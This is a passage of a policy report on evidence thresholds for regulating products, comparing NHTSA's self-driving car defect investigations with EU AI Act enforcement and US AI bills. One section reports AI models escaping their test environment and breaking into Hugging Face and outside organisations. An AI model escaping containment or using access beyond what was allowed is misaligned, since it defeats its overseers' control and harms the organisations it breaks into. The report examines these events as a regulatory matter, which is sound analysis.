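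The EPA's offer was a safe harbour, a rule that reduces the penalty for those who come forward. In the chatbot example, suppose a developer that promptly reports a fault only has to repair it, which costs $5 million. Testing would then cost $3.5 million on average, less than the $9 million average cost of not looking. This works only if outsiders are likely enough to find the fault anyway. If the chance of that were 10 per cent instead of 50, not looking would cost $1.8 million on average, and the developer would again prefer not to test. A safe harbour should also exclude faults that the developer has known about for some time, or it will reward concealment.

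Whistleblower protection makes concealed findings more likely to come out, but employees cannot leak a study that the company never ran. Whistleblower protection alone could even lead a company that fears leaks to commission fewer studies. A duty to test solves this problem, provided that the regulator or an independent body specifies the tests, because a company that can choose its own will be tempted to pick those it expects to pass.

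### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how a regulator should combine an approval threshold, a later threshold for withdrawal, and liability for harm. In their model a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The company pays for research before launch, everyone sees the results, and evidence continues to arrive while the product is on sale. Unless the law intervenes, the company earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Withdrawal is permanent.

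The best combination of liability and standards for approval and withdrawal depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company receives all of the benefit, liability for the full harm is enough, because the company's gains and losses then match society's. If much of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, full liability makes the company abandon research too early. The best policy for such products removes liability and sets lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. When the outside benefits are smaller, the regulator should set both standards at the levels it would choose if it controlled the research. It should also use liability to discourage excessive research, since a company that would profit even from a bad product will keep testing for too long in the hope of approval.

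This case for leniency seems to contradict Tetenov's conclusion that a lenient threshold attracts useless products, because the two models make different assumptions about what the company knows. In Tetenov's model, the company knows more than the regulator and can exploit a low threshold, while in Henry and colleagues' model it is as uncertain as everyone else and may need encouragement to find out. AI developers fall somewhere between these cases, since they may not know whether a chatbot makes psychosis worse but hold the logs that could help answer the question. The argument for leniency is therefore much stronger once outside researchers can see the same data.

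Henry and colleagues cite aircraft certification as an example of lenient approval backed by liability. They quote a 2015 audit which found that one manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. This matches their prediction but does not show that the policy was right. Their other example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators certified it 394 days after its first flight, and two of the planes later crashed.

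Later review also has costs, since a company may have built a business around the first decision. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses when a regulator should promise not to reopen a case, given that some information emerges only after an activity has begun, when undoing the activity is expensive.

### Why the thresholds depend on each other

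Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, applies similar reasoning to courts and agencies that decide in stages whether to end or continue a case. Kaplow assumes that the aim is to maximise social welfare. The main result is that the right threshold for one stage depends on the thresholds at the others.

Suppose 80 per cent of cases against harmful products pass the first stage and 90 per cent of those pass the second. The maker of a harmful product then faces a final penalty in 72 per cent of cases. If the regulator tightens the second threshold so that only half of the cases that reach it pass, that share drops to 40 per cent. Letting every case pass the first stage would raise the share only to 50 per cent, and would subject many more makers of harmless products to investigation.

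Kaplow offers a way to weigh the cost of groundless suits against the loss of good cases in which only the defendant holds the evidence, but does not set a universal threshold. Allan Erbsen's review of the article for Jotwell observes that it leaves out values other than welfare, and that the word "justice" does not appear in its 120 pages. A person who never gets a hearing may have a grievance even if the screening rule is efficient on average.

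### Deadlines, expiry, bonds and the burden of producing evidence

A deadline does little unless missing it has a consequence, and the simplest consequence is automatic expiry. If the useless drug in the earlier example earns its $400 million evenly over four years, a provisional approval that expires after two years limits the profit to $200 million, and submitting the drug no longer pays. But even with a confirmatory trial already under way, the cancer drugs that earned regular approval took a median of 2.8 years to do so. A two-year limit would have taken more than half of them off the market before then. The expiry date therefore has to allow for how long an honest study takes, and the regulator should require the study to begin before it grants provisional approval.

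A bond can be more precise. The company deposits money when it receives provisional approval and loses it if the product fails the second stage. In the drug example, a bond of $200 million is enough, because a useless drug that passes the first stage then nets $200 million instead of $400 million. An effective drug with a 10 per cent chance of failing the second stage would lose $20 million on average. A large company may be able to afford that, but a start-up might not be able to raise the deposit. An insurer could put up the money for a fee, and would presumably charge more for a drug it doubted.

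Bonds also deter strategic complaints. US federal courts generally require a private party seeking a temporary order against an opponent to provide security, which compensates the opponent if the order proves wrongful. In the rival's dossier example, a $9.8 million bond would remove the profit from an unfounded complaint, assuming the second stage always exposes such complaints. The regulator should require a bond only from competitors who ask for a restriction, because few injured users could afford one and they would not profit from a false alarm.

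When a provisional measure restricts a product, the effect of expiry depends on who has to act next.

| Who has to act next | If the measure expires at the deadline | If the measure stays until someone acts |
|---|---|---|
| The company, which holds the data | It gains by withholding them | It gains by handing them over |
| The regulator, which has the data | It has to finish its review | It can leave the measure in place indefinitely |

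Neither default works in both situations, but a regulator can combine them. The restriction stays in force while the regulator waits for the data it specified. Once the company delivers the data, the restriction lapses if the regulator does not justify it within a fixed period. This would address Judge Lin's worry about companies that hold back documents, because delay would only prolong the restriction. The regulator must define the data narrowly at the outset, or it could postpone its own deadline by asking for more.

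The rule requires whoever holds evidence to produce it. This burden of production is different from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Pepaxto. A chatbot company can hand over logs, with users' identities removed, much more easily than anyone else can reconstruct them, but it cannot produce a five-year study of psychosis that nobody has carried out. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, putting the entire burden on companies also distorts their spending: a company that can sell nothing until it has revealed the harm spends too much on investigation and too little on development. They conclude that the regulator should investigate as well when a company's research reveals nothing.

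## US defect investigations of automated vehicles

US carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them, whereas drugmakers need the FDA's permission. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects in vehicles already on the road. It starts with scattered reports about a widely used product, as a chatbot regulator would, and needs stronger evidence for each more forceful step. Its recent cases include Tesla's driver-assistance software and the driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo. In both cases, the suspected defect is the software's behavior.

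### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA receives more than 6,000 public complaints in an average month, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers also report injuries, property damage and warranty claims, and since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Screeners discard complaints unrelated to safety, and investigators rate the rest on a grid of severity against frequency. The generic grid has five frequency levels and three ratings. A fault that could kill without warning gets the middle rating even at the lowest frequency, while a fault likely to cause only minor injuries gets it at the highest. As under the cost-ratio rule, a worse harm justifies action on fewer incidents.

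The table compares the target times for the later steps with the times NHTSA actually took. The actual times come from an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2023), *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*.

| Step | What NHTSA needs to take it | What it can then do | Target | Average, 2018–2019 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | Enough evidence of a potential safety defect | Demand data and documents from the manufacturer | 120 days | 617 days |
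| Engineering analysis | Open questions that call for more data or tests | Test vehicles and question other manufacturers | 365 days | 1,001 days |
| Recall request, then order | Sufficient evidence of a defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Ask for a recall, order one, or have the Justice Department sue | – | – |
| Recall query | Doubt about the remedy or the notice to owners | Demand data on how the recall went | 120 days | 488 days |

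Of the 27 investigations in that sample, 26 missed their time targets. Eleven were still open, so the averages understate how long the investigations took. In a 2021 sample of eight cases, preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days, but four of the cases were also unfinished. Staff blamed the delays on their workload, manufacturers' requests for more time, and the priority staff gave to cooperative relations with manufacturers. The grid was also a weaker threshold in practice than on paper, because 41 per cent of the records lacked a priority score.

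Neither the preliminary evaluation nor the engineering analysis takes a vehicle off the road. If the evidence remains insufficient, NHTSA closes the case, so the default favours the manufacturer. The agency's main power at these stages is to demand information, and the penalties for refusing are modest. In a December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA (2025) cited fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. A company that ignored one request for a year could owe about $10 million, though a court could also order it to answer.

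NHTSA can set a very low threshold for its first step because the early steps restrict nothing. On 9 October 2026 it began reviewing a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports, no crashes, and three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence. According to CBT News, NHTSA has also dropped cases, including its inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that drives a parked car to its owner.

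NHTSA seldom has to prove a defect at the final step because manufacturers usually recall first. In 2019 it opened 37 investigations and oversaw 966 recalls. The agency says its regular talks with manufacturers lead them to recall vehicles earlier. But a voluntary recall leaves open whether the evidence would have met the legal standard, as does a settlement in a collective lawsuit.

### Tesla Autopilot

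Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Crews had marked many of these scenes with cones, flares or lit arrows, which an attentive driver should have noticed.

| Date | Step | Crashes on record | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
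| 13 August 2021 | Preliminary evaluation opens | 11 at emergency scenes | 0 |
| 8 June 2022 | Upgrade to engineering analysis | 16 at such scenes; 191 reviewed in all | 299 |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files a recall of about 2 million vehicles | – | 851 |
| 25 April 2024 | Engineering analysis closes; recall query opens | 956 reviewed; at least 13 fatal crashes linked to misuse | 986 |
| 6 May 2024 | NHTSA questions Tesla about the remedy | 20 since the software update | 997 |

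NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) dates the engineering analysis from June 2022 to April 2024, a span of 687 days compared with a target of 365.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. So only 22 per cent of the 956 crashes fitted the original suspicion that drivers had stopped watching the road.

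None of these figures shows that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA relied instead on how the crashes happened. When it closed the analysis, it found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and that this could foreseeably lead drivers to disengage from driving and cause avoidable crashes.

Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. It maintains that its cars have fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on. That comparison is weak because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway. Even a sound comparison wouldn't settle the dispute, because a system can reduce crashes overall and still cause some that a better check on the driver's attention would have prevented.

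Tesla filed the recall 57 days after NHTSA first met with the company to raise its concerns, on 16 October 2023 (NHTSA, 2024). NHTSA had spent most of the 794 days before that meeting gathering evidence. It's hard to know whether it needed all of that evidence, since Tesla might have refused a recall in 2022 and the agency might then have lost in court. But the remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks, and a measure that costs so little is worth taking on fairly weak evidence. The legal test for a recall, an unreasonable risk, does not explicitly take the cost of the remedy into account.

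NHTSA opened the query into the remedy on the day it closed the engineering analysis. It was concerned about the crashes since the update, and also that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles (98.8 per cent) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate measures only installation. The query is supposed to establish whether drivers now pay more attention. It appears to be still open in early December 2026, more than 950 days after it began, although the target was 120 days.

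### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo after media reports that a single Waymo car had driven around such a bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that 2,000 vehicles are affected.

Waymo had already noticed a problem when NHTSA opened its case. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a routine software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car would stop for a bus, decide that it was in the bus's way, and move off to clear the path. The first known case came on 22 September. Waymo's safety committee approved a fix on 30 October. All affected cars had it by 17 November, a month after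 NHTSA opened the case and before the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

The Austin school district recorded 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, and asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to, but did not order it to stop. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo also pointed out that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

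More incidents followed in Austin. The NTSB, a separate federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining two of them, from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA closed its earlier evaluation and replaced it with the query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is still open and has produced no finding.

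The later incidents show that the problem persisted, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, whereas the period since then includes about nine months of school. If, to use invented numbers, NHTSA had counted 40 incidents before the fix was complete and 60 afterwards, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than seven. If the number of cars or trips also grew, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further.

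Waymo says in reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This evidence has a similar weakness, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and an authority pursues it.

Waymo can settle the question by dividing the number of violations by the number of stopped school buses its cars have encountered. NHTSA's December 2025 letter asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle. If the updated cars illegally passed none of about 3,000 stopped buses, that would establish with 95 per cent confidence that their violation rate was below one in 1,000. This conclusion would apply only to the software tested, and a routine update introduced the original fault.

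The two cases suggest that NHTSA's steps are too slow for software that companies can change in weeks. Waymo filed its recall 54 days after NHTSA opened its evaluation, while Tesla filed 851 days after. By the time NHTSA sent Waymo its long list of questions, the cars had been running the new software for over two weeks. The slow steps are now useful mostly for checking whether the remedy worked.

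### California's permits

Unlike NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues companies permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public, and it can suspend those permits.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video.

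The DMV acted 22 days after a single crash. One crash is very weak evidence of how often driverless taxis injure people, but this one showed that the software had failed to recognise that someone was under the car. A rare event can be strong evidence when it reveals a fault that will recur in the same circumstances. Cruise accepted that this fault could recur when it recalled 950 vehicles that November to change how they behave after a collision.

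The suspension was provisional, but Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was not the only cause.

California's DMV imposed a narrower restriction in November 2026, after three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its cars off freeways. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone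 and that it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving.

The DMV also had evidence beyond these incidents. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had recalled its software because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo itself restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, as NHTSA noted at the time. It later resumed freeway service, and the problem recurred. A second failure after an attempted correction is stronger evidence than a first, because it also casts doubt on the company's ability to tell when it has solved the problem.

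Waymo's cars can still use California roads other than freeways, so a mistaken ban would lengthen some trips but would not close the service. It would also make travel less safe if some passengers switched to human drivers who crash more often. Delay hurts the company under the ban, because it has to satisfy the DMV before its cars can return to the freeway, whereas under NHTSA's procedure the cars keep driving while the agency waits for answers. Waymo went further than California required and paused freeway rides in every market. By the end of November it had also issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

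These cases don't show that California's approach is better overall. The DMV can act fast partly because companies need its permission to operate, and a state that used this power freely might lead them to leave before they had driven enough miles to show whether their cars are safe. Early restriction also doesn't always require a permit system. When it emerged in 2026 that Waymo's cars could drive into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits before it had a final remedy, and NHTSA recorded that every affected vehicle had the interim update by 20 April. Waymo could impose these limits at once because it owns its whole fleet, and the recall system probably made it more willing to do so.

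### Crash counts without exposure

Crash reports now reach NHTSA quickly, while chatbot regulators still have trouble getting timely reports of harm. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo notified it the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an evaluation before the end of the month. The reports also help later in an investigation. When NHTSA (2026) upgraded a separate investigation of how Tesla's software handles poor visibility, it listed seven crashes and six possibly related incidents by their mandatory report numbers. The EU AI Act requires some AI developers to report incidents, but most chatbot harms involve no event as easy to recognise as a collision.

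The reports count crashes but not the miles driven or the hazards encountered, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. They also include crashes that the automated system did not cause. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites an analysis that found human drivers caused the vast majority of Waymo's reported accidents. The counts are not comparable across manufacturers either, because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous.

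Waymo says that its cars reduce crashes involving pedestrians by 92 per cent. If that is right, replacing a city's human drivers with Waymo cars would reduce such crashes, even while NHTSA received more reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. A low average crash rate would not justify leaving the school-bus fault in place, however, because Waymo could fix it without giving up that benefit. A defect of that kind is better judged by comparing the car with the same car running better software. The comparison with human drivers is useful when deciding whether to take the whole fleet off the road, because they would replace it.

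NHTSA has struggled with baselines in ordinary cars too. An older audit, summarised by National Law Review, found that the agency did not consistently work out what its early-warning data would look like without a defect, so it could not separate a meaningful pattern from random variation. With driverless cars, the missing figures exist because the vehicles record every trip. The agency can demand them, as it did with the school buses, but it must first open an investigation and then wait for the company's answer.

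## Evidence thresholds for frontier AI models in law and company policy

NHTSA can demand a carmaker's records once it has opened an investigation. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand an AI developer's records without suspecting any harm. It needs stronger grounds to test the developer's model, and even stronger grounds to ask the developer to change it.

These powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into chatbots and other products. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks". The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and biological incidents among these risks.

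### The EU ladder, article by article

| Article | What it allows | Evidence it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel alerts the AI Office | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk | The AI Office processes the alert within two weeks |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and information | None about harm | Set in each request |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | Too little information from Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate | Set in each request for access |
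| 93 | The Commission asks for measures that reduce a risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | None |
| 93 | The Commission asks the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Only that the step be "necessary and appropriate" | None |

The EU's scientific panel on AI has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. *Article 90*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets them send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. They can do this when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even without a test result or a victim. They must set out the facts and their reasons in the alert.

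The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the EU's scientific panel on AI, or 31 of its 60 members, to agree before the panel issues an alert. Only a third, or 20, have to agree before the panel asks the Commission to demand documents from a company. If 25 members who know cybersecurity well suspect a model and the other 35 are unsure, the 25 can seek evidence but cannot send an alert. This protects companies from a damaging accusation by a minority, but it also makes the panel slow to warn of a danger that few people understand.

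Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, which postpones the start of the two weeks. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

To get documents, the Commission has to show only that it needs the information to check whether the company complies with the Act. This fits the cost-ratio rule for the same reason that the demand for chatbot logs does.

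The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the documents were not enough to establish whether the company complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office or outside experts test the model and may ask for its source code. An alert from the panel is the obvious reason to investigate a systemic risk, but the AI Office can start an investigation without one. It first has to consult a board of representatives from the member states.

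Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets the clearest standard of evidence. The European Commission may ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. This standard requires much less than proof of harm, but the concern must come from an evaluation, so incident reports alone are not enough.

The same article allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the phrase about serious concern does not appear in that provision. Taken literally, the text requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a safeguard but not before it can ask for a recall. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall is harsher than a safeguard. Even so, neither the Commission nor the company can tell from the wording how much evidence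 a recall requires.

Article 93 also has no default rule, since it sets no date on which a restriction expires or comes up for review. A company can avoid a measure by offering commitments. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The article does not require a later check, like NHTSA's recall queries, on whether the commitments worked.

A developer that defies the Commission can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with sales of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, about 60 times what a carmaker would owe for ignoring one NHTSA request for a year.

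The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the standards in Articles 90, 92 and 93, but it changed who supervises finished products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the AI Office alone now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A national authority can ask the AI Office to assess such a product if the authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach. That sounds stricter than the panel's "reason to suspect", even though the authority can only ask for an assessment.

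### Incident reports and national restrictions

Article 73 requires the maker of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes hiring software, to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If somebody has died, the company must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. A death therefore triggers the duty on weaker evidence than a lesser harm does, which is consistent with the cost-ratio rule.

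The company may send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Such a rule would have helped NHTSA, which sent Waymo its list of questions after Waymo had replaced the faulty software on every car.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The duty has had little chance to work, because the July amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, Article 73 would not require OpenAI to report a psychosis that ChatGPT made worse, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system.

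Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for companies to stay silent, although a report can still lead to an investigation.

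Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, the company has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to do so, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market.

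Authorities in other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified. If one does, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified within six months of the notification. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the periods are 30 and 60 days.

If nobody objects, the restriction is therefore confirmed, and the authority does not have to prove its case again. The weakness is that a restriction can be confirmed without anyone else examining the evidence. An authority in another country may have little reason to study a product that nobody there has complained about. The company cannot lodge the objection that starts a review, although the notification includes its arguments and it can go to court. Since the AI Office now supervises products like ChatGPT, Article 79 matters mainly where one company builds a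 product on another's model.

### The first use of the EU powers

The Commission already had a case to consider when its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models had escaped their environment and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and to the AI Office. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

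The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of those developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

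In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed since. It mentions no qualified alert, evaluation or restriction.

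Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission seems to have used only the lowest of them against these two companies. That is reasonable if it lacks the documents. The companies have admitted the breaches, so the open question is whether more will happen. To answer it, the AI Office needs the number of test runs as well as a list of breaches, because ten breaches in 100 runs would suggest a model that escapes whenever it can, while ten in a million would point towards rare faults in the test environment.

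Limited staffing may slow the next step, as it reportedly did at NHTSA. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all AI Office staff working on AI safety.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exemption puts such testing outside the Act, and legal experts raise similar doubts in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The duty to report is also disputed. Herbosch, who sits on the Commission's scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the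 Hugging Face breach but that companies may not have to report future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report.

A dangerous fault in a new model is likely to appear first in the developer's own tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the Commission will learn of such faults before release only when companies choose to report them.

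### What the US government would have to prove

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the proposals before it differ mainly in who has to prove what. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

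Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require the outside evaluators who test models to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. In reply, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

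The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than "catastrophic" does. Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but only after a year of laboratory work. The risk would be catastrophic and perhaps quite probable, but a judge might not call it imminent until the work was nearly finished. An imminence test reverses the cost-ratio rule, because it requires strong evidence when the loss would be largest.

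Blocking a widely used model would harm many people if the government were wrong, and a judge can stop an agency that acts carelessly or for political reasons. These are reasons to make the government go to court, but the model need not stay in use while the judge decides. California's DMV also relied on an imminent hazard when it took Waymo's cars off freeways, but it did so without first going to court. An AI restriction could also take effect first, with a court reviewing it within a few days.

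Other proposals rely less on proof of danger. Mills describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, or about $91 million for a violation lasting a year. To impose such a penalty, the government has to show that a company broke a rule, which is usually easier than showing that its model is about to cause a catastrophe.

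The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put more of the burden on developers by barring them from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a government testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026, and Soares notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that goes further than the leaked draft. His proposal would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

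A large jump in capability would be enough to start this wait, without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous. This avoids arguments about weak evidence, but it also delays harmless models. The wait resembles a provisional measure with an expiry date, and its value depends on what testers can learn in that time. Sixty days is enough to run many automated tests and have outside experts attack the model, but it is probably too short to study whether novices can carry out dangerous laboratory work with the model's help. The law needs a default rule for what happens if the wait ends before that question is answered.

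Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some force against compulsory testing, because Anthropic already pays for much of that testing and a new competitor would have to start paying for it. It is less convincing against the wait, which would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The wait could still help those companies if it also stopped a rival from catching up through a sudden jump.

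### Precautionary safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have imposed safeguards on themselves with much less evidence than Anthropic's draft would require of the government. Anthropic's safety policy called for stricter safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company adopted these safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could give such help, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic added software that checked conversations and blocked those that seemed to concern such weapons, and it tightened security around the model's weights.

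One small trial shows why the wording of Anthropic's rule mattered. Participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 points either way. The second group scored about 2.5 times as high, but given the margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic needed proof of safety, so an inconclusive result meant that the safeguards applied, whereas a company that needed proof of danger could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

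OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability was that a system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the system met this threshold, and did the same with GPT-5 a month later. The safeguards included monitors for dangerous biological content and the power to ban accounts.

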